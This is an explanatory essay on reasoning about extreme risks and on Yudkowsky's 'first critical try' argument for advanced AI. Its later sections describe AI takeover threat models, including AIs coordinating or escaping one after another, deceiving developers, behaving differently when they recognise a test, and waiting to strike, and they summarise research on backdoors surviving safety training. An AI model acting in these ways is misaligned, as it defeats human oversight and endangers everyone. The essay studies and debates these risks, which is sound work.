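An existential catastrophe makes *L* so large that almost any warning seems worth acting on. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A precaution that costs $1 trillion, a little under 1% of the world's annual output, would then be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion future lives. If those lives count as much as present ones, the threshold falls to one in 100 billion.

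Nobody can tell a risk of one in 100 billion from a risk of zero, so critics say the rule now justifies too much. Anyone with a frightening enough story could demand a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky described this problem himself in 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. The rule may also fail to give an answer. Halting AI research might prevent one extinction but leave humanity without the means to prevent another, so both halting and continuing risk an enormous loss.

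The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that the benefit of reducing extinction risk may be smaller than it appears. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one. The benefit becomes astronomical only if later centuries are much safer, and people who believe the risk is high have to explain why they would be. Some of them expect that a superintelligence that does what people want would keep humanity safe afterwards.

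Yudkowsky's main reply is that he doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, because he thinks building superintelligence would probably end in disaster. Even a 1% chance would justify very large sacrifices to save the eight billion people now alive, without any appeal to future generations. The objection is still a good one against people who can't say whether the chance is 1% or one in a billion and think the difference doesn't matter.

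### Prophets who turned out to be right

After a disaster, journalists usually find someone who predicted it. Richard Clarke, who had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before September 11, and R. P. Eddy, another former White House official, wrote *Warnings* (2017) about such people. The book calls them Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies no one believed. Clarke and Eddy say people ignored them partly because of "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss the possibility of a disaster because nothing like it has happened before.

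Clarke and Eddy suggest judging a warning partly by who gives it. The Cassandras they studied tended to be proven experts who relied on data, questioned accepted views and felt personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many were also anxious or hard to get on with. Clarke and Eddy then looked for people who might be Cassandras about dangers still to come, including a pandemic, an asteroid, rising seas and AI, for which their candidate was Yudkowsky.

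A Cassandra is by definition someone whose warning was right. Clarke and Eddy therefore drew their criteria from people whose warnings had come true, but many people whose warnings came to nothing may also have been expert, worried and difficult. Initial occurrence syndrome has the same weakness, since most disasters that have never happened won't happen next year either. The financial analyst Meredith Whitney, one of Clarke and Eddy's own examples, correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In December 2010 she predicted between 50 and 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local borrowers, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing close to that happened the next year.

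False alarms can also do harm. After a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. About 450 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. But people may exaggerate how common such mistakes are. In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and concluded that only four, including swine flu, were really false alarms. Some of the other cases were still undecided. Their list came from alarms that someone had complained about, so it can't show how many warnings people forgot.

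Suppose again that one warning in 1,000 is true, and that 80% of the people who give true warnings meet Clarke and Eddy's criteria, compared with 10% of those who give false ones. Among 1,000 warnings, the criteria would pick out about 100 false ones and most likely the true one. A warning that passed would have about a one in 126 chance of being true, so acting on it would be worthwhile if the loss were more than 126 times the cost of acting, rather than 1,000 times. If half of the people who give false warnings met the criteria, the chance would be only about one in 625. To find out which share is closer to the truth, someone would have to score many warnings before anyone knew how they turned out.

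The same caution applies to Yudkowsky. The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky, at about 20, had expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. One bad forecast from that long ago is weak evidence about AI. But people who cite his early concern about AI as a sign of good judgement should also consider the nanotechnology forecast.

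## Black swans and what a clean record can show

People with Clarke and Eddy's initial occurrence syndrome treat a clean record as evidence of safety, which it often is. Taleb thinks this evidence is least reliable for the events he calls black swans.

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives the three conditions for a black swan: nothing in the past convincingly points to the event's possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to the black swans of Australia. Until Europeans reached Australia, they were certain that all swans were white.

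The condition about explanations builds hindsight bias into the definition. Oddly, whether an event counts as a black swan then depends partly on what people think about it afterwards. On a strict reading, a disaster that was never explained wouldn't qualify, and neither would human extinction, because nobody would be left to explain it. Taleb would hardly insist on this reading, since his argument about preparation requires only that an event is extreme and that past experience gave no convincing sign of it.

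Past experience may warn some people of an event but not others. Taleb writes that the attacks of September 11 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. In his technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he makes the same point with a turkey, whose slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. He concludes that nobody can draw up an objective list of black swans.

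### Whether an AI catastrophe would be a black swan

People have warned about badly programmed superintelligence since at least 2002, so it is hard to call an AI catastrophe unimaginable. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan more broadly than as an unimaginable event. It uses the term for an extreme event that is surprising given someone's knowledge or beliefs. This covers events that nobody has thought of, events that other people know about but decision-makers don't, and events that people know about but judge too unlikely to expect.

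An AI catastrophe could surprise a minister who had never heard the argument that AI might cause one, even if others knew it well. Most people who have heard the argument and aren't worried think the probability is negligible. Even someone who expects a catastrophe may have no idea how it would happen, so the details could surprise everyone.

These kinds of ignorance have different remedies. Spare hospital beds and other general preparations help against events nobody has thought of, and a good briefing helps a minister who hasn't heard what others know. Someone who has considered a danger and judged it very unlikely needs a better argument about its probability. The dispute about AI is mostly with people like this, so telling them that unforeseen disasters happen doesn't help much.

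Haugen and Vinnem (2015) want to keep the term "black swan" for events that nobody has thought of, because they believe Aven's wider definition leads to poor risk management. Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, a Norwegian oil and gas industry report to which Aven contributed, uses the term broadly enough to include events that people had ignored. Used this way, the term can serve as an excuse, as when British government departments applied it to Covid-19. An AI catastrophe would be a black swan only on the broad definition, for the people who had dismissed it but not for Yudkowsky.

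Taleb also suggests that a disaster does less harm if people expect it. If people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, he argues, fewer would have lived on the coast and a warning system would have been in place. "What you know cannot really hurt you," he writes. But knowledge protects people only if they can act on it and do so. The flood-plain owners Kates studied knew about floods, but many still let their precautions lapse.

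### Fat tails

Taleb separates black swans from fat tails more sharply than Yudkowsky does. A fat tail is a feature of the outcomes, while a black swan depends on what somebody knew. Taleb calls a rare and extreme event a grey swan if a statistician has allowed for it.

He explains fat tails by comparing height with wealth. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. But if they have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it. An extreme total usually comes from several moderately unusual values in a thin-tailed distribution like height, but from a single enormous value in a fat-tailed one like wealth.

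On a bell curve, about one value in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, but only about one in a billion is more than six above it. Fat tails shrink much more slowly. In a power law, a common kind of fat tail, the probability of an event larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, disasters that kill at least two million people are half as common as those that kill at least one million, and the same ratio holds for 20 million and ten million.

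*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined 2,500 years of data and found that deaths from pandemics have an extremely fat tail. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), the tail exponent α for pandemics is below 1. A power law with such a low α has no finite average. The sample average never settles as more pandemics are added, because eventually one is large enough to move it. The world's population limits how many people a real pandemic can kill, so the true average is finite, but a few of the largest pandemics still account for most of it. Deaths from car accidents are much steadier, so last year's total is a good guide to this year's, but a year without a pandemic is hardly any guide to the long-run toll of pandemics.

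Taleb points out that fat tails make moderate deviations rarer, rather than making large deviations more frequent in general. About 68% of the values on a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average. In distributions with fatter tails, such as those in financial markets, the share is between 75% and 95%. People who live with a fat-tailed risk may therefore see a calmer record than people who live with a thin-tailed one.

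### A bet that usually looks good

A clean record can mislead. Yudkowsky imagines a bet with a 98% chance of winning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. The bet loses money on average, but the chance of playing 34 rounds without a loss is 0.98^34, or about 50%. If 1,000 people each played 34 rounds, about half would finish $340 ahead, even though the average result across the whole group would be a loss of about $347 per person. After 100 rounds, about 13% would still have a perfect record.

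The perfect record is some evidence that the bet is safe. Suppose a player starts out thinking it equally likely that the bet is the one Yudkowsky describes or a safe one that pays $10 every time. The safe bet always produces 34 wins in a row, and the dangerous one does so half the time. After 34 wins, the player should therefore think the safe bet twice as likely as the dangerous one. Another round then has an expected gain of a little over $3, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the bet is the dangerous one and the player will eventually lose $1,000 if play continues.

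A real trader may not find out for years. Yudkowsky repeats Taleb's story of one who went six years without a losing quarter and made nearly $80 million, then lost $300 million in one catastrophe.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Yudkowsky's other example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), is more complicated. John Meriwether, a former vice-chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1997. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* gives the fund's returns as 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997.

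Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) mostly bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) describes a 1994 trade in which the fund bought $2 billion of US government bonds with 29½ years to run, which looked cheap compared with 30-year bonds, and bet against $2 billion of the 30-year bonds. Six months later it took a profit of $25 million. That was little more than 1% of the value of the bonds it had bought, but about twice the $12 million of its own money that it had used. Trades like this earned high returns only because the fund borrowed nearly all the money.

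On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on its debt. Investors around the world rushed to buy the safest securities, and prices that LTCM had expected to converge moved apart. The fund lost $550 million on August 21, according to Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*, and $1.8 billion over the month, or 44% of its capital. On September 23, fourteen banks and brokerage firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. They had their money back by the end of 1999.

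Yudkowsky's figures are nearly right. He describes the $125 billion as leverage, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, gives it as roughly the fund's total assets at the end of August. That is more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital the fund had in January. By the end of August, the fund had only $2.3 billion of capital left, so its assets were about 54 times its capital.

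The founders later called the market conditions of 1998 a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from what they expected. On a bell curve, a rise or fall that large would happen about once in 10^23 trials. Yudkowsky replies that the event obviously wasn't that improbable. Taleb argues more generally that anyone who sees a deviation this extreme should conclude that the bell curve was the wrong model, even if they had been almost certain of it before.

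MacKenzie argues in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of a history of financial models, that LTCM's partners allowed for the possibility that their model was wrong. They deliberately made its estimates pessimistic. The model predicted that the fund's value would vary by 14.5% a year, and the actual figure was only 11%. The partners typically found correlations of 0.1 or less between their bets, but they ran their calculations with 0.3. They also worked out what would happen in a stock market crash or if European monetary union failed, and bought protection against an Italian default. They told potential investors that a sudden rush to safe securities was one of the biggest and rarest risks. In Aven's terms, they knew about the event that ruined them but thought it too unlikely, or too mild, to make them borrow less.

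MacKenzie blames the fund's imitators for part of the disaster. LTCM's profits had encouraged other firms to copy its trades, so when some of them had to sell in 1998, prices moved against all the others. The partners had calculated their correlations from five years of data, much of it from before the copying was so widespread. If MacKenzie is right, LTCM's good record helped make its future less like its past. He notes that in early 1998 the fund's ratio of assets to capital was about 27 to 1, the same as the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year. Yudkowsky thinks that so much borrowing almost guaranteed that any black swan would destroy LTCM. The comparison with the banks suggests that what the fund owned and who else owned it mattered a great deal.

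### What zero failures can prove

After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

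For the player who has won 34 rounds in a row, the limit is about 9%, far above the true rate of 2%. The player would need about 150 wins in a row to rule out a 2% chance of loss. The bet is profitable on average only if the chance of loss is below about 1%, which would take roughly 300 wins in a row to show.

The limit can be high even for a long record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the 81 years since then are comparable trials, the annual risk could be as high as 3.6%, and at that rate the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 20 years would be slightly more than half. The true risk may be far lower, but showing that would require evidence other than the 81 years.

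The calculation also assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones. If a farmer has fed a turkey for 1,000 days, the rule puts the turkey's chance of dying tomorrow at no more than 0.3%, even if tomorrow is the day before Thanksgiving. The arithmetic is correct, but that day is unlike the earlier ones. Similarly, a harmless record with today's AI systems can support an upper limit on the risk from similar systems, but not from much stronger ones that can do things these can't. The rule can also overstate the risk if engineers have fixed faults along the way, because the next trial may then be safer than the average of the earlier ones.

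### What survivors can learn from their own history

People can only study a history in which humans have not gone extinct. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could kill everyone, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcano eruptions and exploding stars.

In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption in one period, 45 would have an eruption that kills everyone, and five would have one that people survive. Only five of the 55 planets where people are still alive, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their records, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

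Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out some of the evidence. Life rarely lasts long on a planet with so many deadly eruptions, so people's long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so people should trust the record. Suppose they find two eruptions in the last 22 periods. That whole history, including their survival, is about 5,000 times more likely if the chance of an eruption is one in 11 than if it is one in two.

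Thomas asks us to imagine a Martian who studies Earth's history. The Martian would have been alive whatever happened on Earth, so survival doesn't bias what they see. They would infer from our long survival that fatal eruptions are rare here. We have the same evidence, so we should draw the same conclusion.

We would learn less from the Earth's survival if someone had chosen the Earth because it survived. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had chosen the same ten people at random when they were young, it would be impressive that they had all lived to 100. An investor who looks for funds with a perfect record likewise learns almost nothing from that record.

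Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute one step, which is that people should match their estimates to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Gallow, another philosopher, defends a view similar to theirs. But Thomas's argument seems stronger, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even though we couldn't have had any other.

If so, humanity's long survival is evidence that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe us out. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the natural risk of extinction below about one in 67,000 a year. We can learn very little about AI from this record, because AI existed in almost none of those years. Thomas acknowledges that there is little evidence to go on when a disaster would come from a new technology.

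### Whether lack of precedent should lower the estimate

A sceptic can argue that the record should still make us less worried about the next new technology. People have often predicted that a new technology would destroy humanity, and none has.

A clean record should make people less confident in predictions of catastrophe, but how much less depends on what each side expected to see by now. Someone who was sure in 1950 that nuclear weapons would end civilization within 30 years was wrong, and should have become less confident in whatever led them to say so. Yudkowsky expects extinction only from an AI much more capable than any that exists, so he and the sceptic both predicted that humanity would still be here. Its survival so far therefore doesn't support either view, and Yudkowsky has to find support for his elsewhere.

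The sceptic has a better argument, which is that such predictions have a poor record in general. Suppose someone lists 100 technologies that serious people feared would wipe out humanity. None of them did, so the 3/*n* rule puts the risk from the next one at no more than about 3%, if it is comparable to the others. This would greatly reassure someone who had started with an estimate of 50%, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. The limit also depends on how many technologies whoever writes the list includes, since it is about 26% with ten and 0.3% with 1,000.

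We have more direct evidence about some feared technologies. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Taleb and his co-authors give the opposite example of an asteroid heading for the Earth. They argue that it would be foolish to object that nobody has seen this particular asteroid hit anything, because scientists can generalize from earlier impacts and calculate the effects.

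Superintelligence has no precedent, harmless or otherwise, and nobody has a calculation of its risk that most experts accept. The lack of precedent should therefore make people less certain of any estimate of that risk, high or low, but it is a weak reason to choose a low one.

### Taleb and Tetlock on forecasting extreme events

Skilled forecasters may do better where the past record can't settle the question, but their value for assessing extreme risks is disputed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues won forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies by finding and training people they call superforecasters. Taleb and colleagues called the use of superforecasting to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". They want governments to act early against dangers that can multiply and spread, such as pandemics, because "evidence follows and never precedes rare impactful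 events".

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb argued mathematically that being right about whether something will happen is different from being right about how much harm it will do. Someone who predicts a win in every round of Yudkowsky's bet will be right 98% of the time but lose money.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that they had never meant the tournaments to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose questions that would be settled soon and that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. On more than 400 of these, the superforecasting programme's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

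They think the two approaches are complementary. Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms a government must accept to catch a given share of real threats, while Taleb's warnings concern how many false alarms it should accept. By their rough estimate, based on the tournaments, a government that wanted to catch 84% of real threats would raise the alarm in 50% of harmless cases if it relied on superforecasters and in 67% if it relied on ordinary forecasters.

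They also argue that Taleb can't avoid estimating probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous, and would limit extreme precautions to risks that can multiply and threaten a whole system. But somebody still has to decide which stories about such risks are too improbable to act on. Otherwise, much as in Pascal's mugging, anyone could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, by telling a worst-case story about it.

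Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a disaster kills more than *x* people. The expected number of deaths from disasters that kill more than *K* people is then

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

A forecaster who knows *P*(*K*) exactly can work out the first part, but not the second, which depends on how much worse than *K* things could get. Suppose a disaster that kills more than a million people has a 1% chance of happening. The first part is then 10,000 deaths. The second part adds another 10,000 if the tail follows a power law with α = 2, but 100,000 if α = 1.1, although the 1% forecast is the same in both cases.

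The formula is correct, and it is a serious objection to judging wars or pandemics by a single probability, but it matters much less for extinction. Taleb notes in his technical book that the two quantities are the same if the harm is constant above the threshold. Extinction meets this condition because its death toll is always the whole population. A yes-or-no forecast is therefore the right kind for extinction, though a good one is difficult to make.

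Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events get rarer, and that it may take centuries to find out which forecasters are good at judging extreme risks. Tetlock's CV (2025) lists two later studies of such forecasts, one on existential risk in general and one on debates about AI risk. Participants can compare their reasons and change their minds, but they can't yet learn from the outcome whether their extinction estimates were any good.

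The two groups also disagree about whether better estimates would change anything. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to raise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president might have done in the autumn of 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had gone from 1% to 10%. Each group chose an example that suits its case. A new estimate matters when it makes a precaution worth taking, and a tenfold increase is much more likely to do that than a rise of two percentage points. The groups also disagree about a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013. Tetlock's group cites it for the point that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb understands it to mean the exact opposite.

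## Why a failure with advanced AI might allow no second attempt

Someone who misjudges the chance of a flood, or an engineer whose levee fails, can learn from the mistake and do better next time. The fifth link in the argument is that AI developers will lose this chance at what Yudkowsky, in his 2022 list, calls the first critical try. Until then they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and a bad enough failure on a stronger system would leave no one to try again.

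Yudkowsky's examples of a strong enough system include one that could hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that could design microscopic machines and pay someone over the internet to mix the ingredients. He doesn't think alignment is impossible, and writes that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which of their ideas worked. But he expects them to have only one attempt. He also expects them to have little time, because he thinks that within two years of one group being able to destroy the world, five others would be too.

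*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that a problem can allow only one attempt even if it contains many smaller problems that people can retry. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe repeatedly, but the company usually gets one chance to succeed before the money runs out. An AI failure doesn't have to be sudden, since developers might watch things go wrong for weeks and still be unable to stop them.

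### Two space probes and the Maginot Line

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, and engineers could send it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a means of repair can itself break. AI developers can fix many faults by retraining a system, but perhaps not a fault that makes the system resist retraining.

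His second example is about novelty. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapour had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the craft prepared to fire its engine. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics. But no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

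The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929, is a symbol of disastrous failure. French commanders had studied the First World War and planned carefully for the next one. They expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

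Yudkowsky chose these examples because they failed, so they are weak evidence of how often first attempts fail. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, succeeded. A reader of *Irretrievability* also pointed out that more careful checking on Earth could have caught the software error, unlike a fault that appears only in space.

Another reader, citing military historians, objected that the Maginot Line did its job, which was to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it. The French then lost the battle. Yudkowsky replied that the French commanders had disregarded war games showing the weakness that cost them the war. But each side in a war gets only one attempt, and one side usually wins. The German attack succeeded even though it was just as much a single gamble.

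People recovered from all three failures. NASA launched another probe to Mars in 1996 with copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments, and the Allies freed France in 1944. Yudkowsky accepts that the loss of Mars Observer was final only for that project. In each case people were still alive to try again, which would not be true after human extinction.

### What having one attempt does and doesn't imply

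In a sense, people make critical tries all the time. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would have no chance to learn from the mistake, but there is no reason to worry because the water is almost certainly safe. Every existential risk has this form, since by definition nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. The claim that superintelligence allows only one attempt therefore describes how bad a failure would be, and gives almost no information about how likely it is.

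A participant in the discussion under *Irretrievability* raised a similar objection, asking what it adds to call a problem "one-shot" when extinction by an asteroid would be just as irreversible. Others answered that an asteroid sets a time limit. If the first mission to deflect it fails and there is time left, people can launch a second, whereas a superintelligence that goes wrong could itself prevent another attempt. Because asteroids behave much alike, people can also practise on harmless ones, as NASA did in 2022 when it changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a probe into it.

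Carlsmith adds that people learn from lesser failures, for instance by catching an AI that tries to take over. They also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface, so NASA had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that developers may have no rehearsal close enough to the real thing. This is a separate claim from the claim that they have only one attempt, and it needs its own evidence.

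### Whether AI systems will ever be able to take over

There is a first critical try only if AI systems at some point gain what Carlsmith calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordinated:** several AIs could take over by working together.
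- **Short-term correlated:** AIs could disempower everyone by each seizing power at about the same time, without coordinating. A war might give them all an opportunity at once, or one might move first and the others follow.
- **Long-term correlated:** the same could happen over a long period, as AIs escaped one after another and people failed to contain them.

Carlsmith thinks people might prevent any single AI from becoming strong enough by keeping power spread widely and improving their defences. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require superintelligent AIs, which could join the attack. People could also try to stop AIs from coordinating, for example by monitoring their communications, although Carlsmith expects this to be difficult when humans can't understand the AIs' work. Stopping coordination also wouldn't prevent AIs from seizing power separately at about the same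 time. Attempts spread over a longer period are easier to survive, since people might have six months to deal with one escape before the next.

If people avoid a unilateral critical try, they may still face another kind, in which several systems would have to go wrong together to cause a catastrophe. How much safer that is depends on how different the systems are. If companies trained them all in similar ways, they could all have the same flaw.

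A misaligned AI also might not try to take over. One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* pointed out that it might only cheat on its tasks or behave erratically. That kind of failure could do serious damage, but people might still be able to correct it.

### The dispute over learning from weaker AI

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Christiano expects toy models of alignment failure to be informative, and he thinks developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, without one big jump from weak AI to strong AI.

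He concedes that there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps abruptly. He also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. In his view, this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder as a scientific problem.

His complaint is partly fair. Yudkowsky allows that people can learn from weaker systems, but elsewhere in the list he is so pessimistic about using those lessons that readers could easily conclude he thinks them worthless. He argues that some problems won't appear until AI is dangerously intelligent, and that others may return after developers have apparently fixed them. One problem he expects to appear late is an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem is about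 average in how early it appears, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it. This is a guess about the order of the problems, not based on any observations.

Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. The later problems matter only if they solve this one, and they can study those problems once they have. But it is hard to know when they have succeeded, because an AI that deceives them very well looks much like an honest one.

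The argument resumed in May 2026 in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. One participant thought Yudkowsky's critics were answering the wrong question, as if someone had asked whether they would sell enough paintings to pay the rent and been told that selling paintings brings in money. Another went back to the 2022 list and thought that Christiano had mildly exaggerated in describing it, but that an earlier description by Sam Marks was accurate.

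Marks then restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. He said this probability depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker AI, such as studying its failures, strengthening society's defences and using it for alignment research. The preparation helps more if they have time, use it well, and work with AI that resembles the stronger systems to come. This cycle of preparation and risk repeats a limited number of times, until there is a catastrophe or people have AIs they can trust to handle the rest.

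Marks therefore accepts that there will be critical tries, and Yudkowsky accepts that people will learn something before them. Marks says their remaining disagreement is quantitative, about how much that preparation is worth, and that the essay did nothing to change his mind. The lost probes show that preparation can fall short, but not how far short it will fall with AI.

Yudkowsky thinks the change from harmless AI to superintelligence will be far greater than the change from a test chamber to space, and that AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood space. He compares the problem to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars. Lending them ten dollars first is a poor test, because a thief would return the ten and wait for the billion. Another participant mentioned Tetlock's point that nothing is truly unique, and was suspicious of any claim that one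 future step will be crucially different from all the earlier ones.

The comparison with the loan is a good argument for one such difference. Even if AI improves smoothly, it may reach a point where a takeover would first succeed, and an AI waiting for that point would give no sign before then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now studies the future of AI, made a related point in the discussion. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy because the capsule works the same way whether or not its passenger is alive, but an AI may recognize a test and behave differently.

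Kokotajlo treats being "first" as a matter of degree. The eleventh flight of a capsule design that has flown safely ten times is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts. A new AI model, however, usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. He suggests that developers could make an attempt less of a first by testing in very realistic conditions, and make it less critical by adding monitoring and backups that limit the harm if it fails.

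### How much preparation could change the odds

Suppose AI passes through five levels, each with a separate 10% risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If preparation makes the risk at each level half that of the level before, the chance of surviving all five rises to about 82%. The table shows these and two other cases, all with invented numbers.

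| What happens to the risk | Risk at each level (%) | Chance of surviving all five |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 59% |
| Halves each time | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 82% |
| Grows by half each time | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8, 50.6 | 19% |
| Starts at 50% and halves each time | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 | 30% |

The risk grows in the third case because stronger systems are harder to align and people don't learn fast enough to keep up. In the last case, they learn as fast as in the second, but the risk at the first level is so high that the learning hardly helps. Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk at the first level is much higher still. He thinks the important question is how much people can learn from AI that isn't yet dangerous, because he doesn't expect people to reach the second level.

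The chance of survival also depends on the number of levels. At a constant 10% risk per level, the chance of surviving 20 levels is only 12%, but if the risk keeps halving from 10%, the chance never falls below about 81%. The result depends, too, on whether the risks are independent. If the risk at every level came from one hidden flaw that had a 10% chance of existing, a society that survived the first level would know that the flaw wasn't there, and the chance at the outset of surviving all five levels would be 90%.

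Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 56% (1 − (2/3)²). He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies carry on with their current plans, largely because competition leaves them little time. His estimate of the overall risk is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the companies down.

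### Whether alignment methods carry over to stronger models

Researchers can't measure the risk from more advanced AI that doesn't exist yet, but they can test whether problems get harder to fix as models grow and whether a method that works on one model works on the next.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes the formula *B* = *aN*^α for the effort *B* needed to reduce a particular problem to a fixed level, where *N* is the model's size or capability. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For example, a model ten times as large needs about four times the effort if α is 0.6, and about 16 times if α is 1.2.

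Canale tested this on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (α = −0.05). For the risky inclinations that models expressed, α was 0.48. The result for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, was too uncertain to classify.

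Canale also planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples. When they didn't know it, the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five sizes. This illustrates, on a small scale, Yudkowsky's worry that developers will fix the problems they know about and miss the others.

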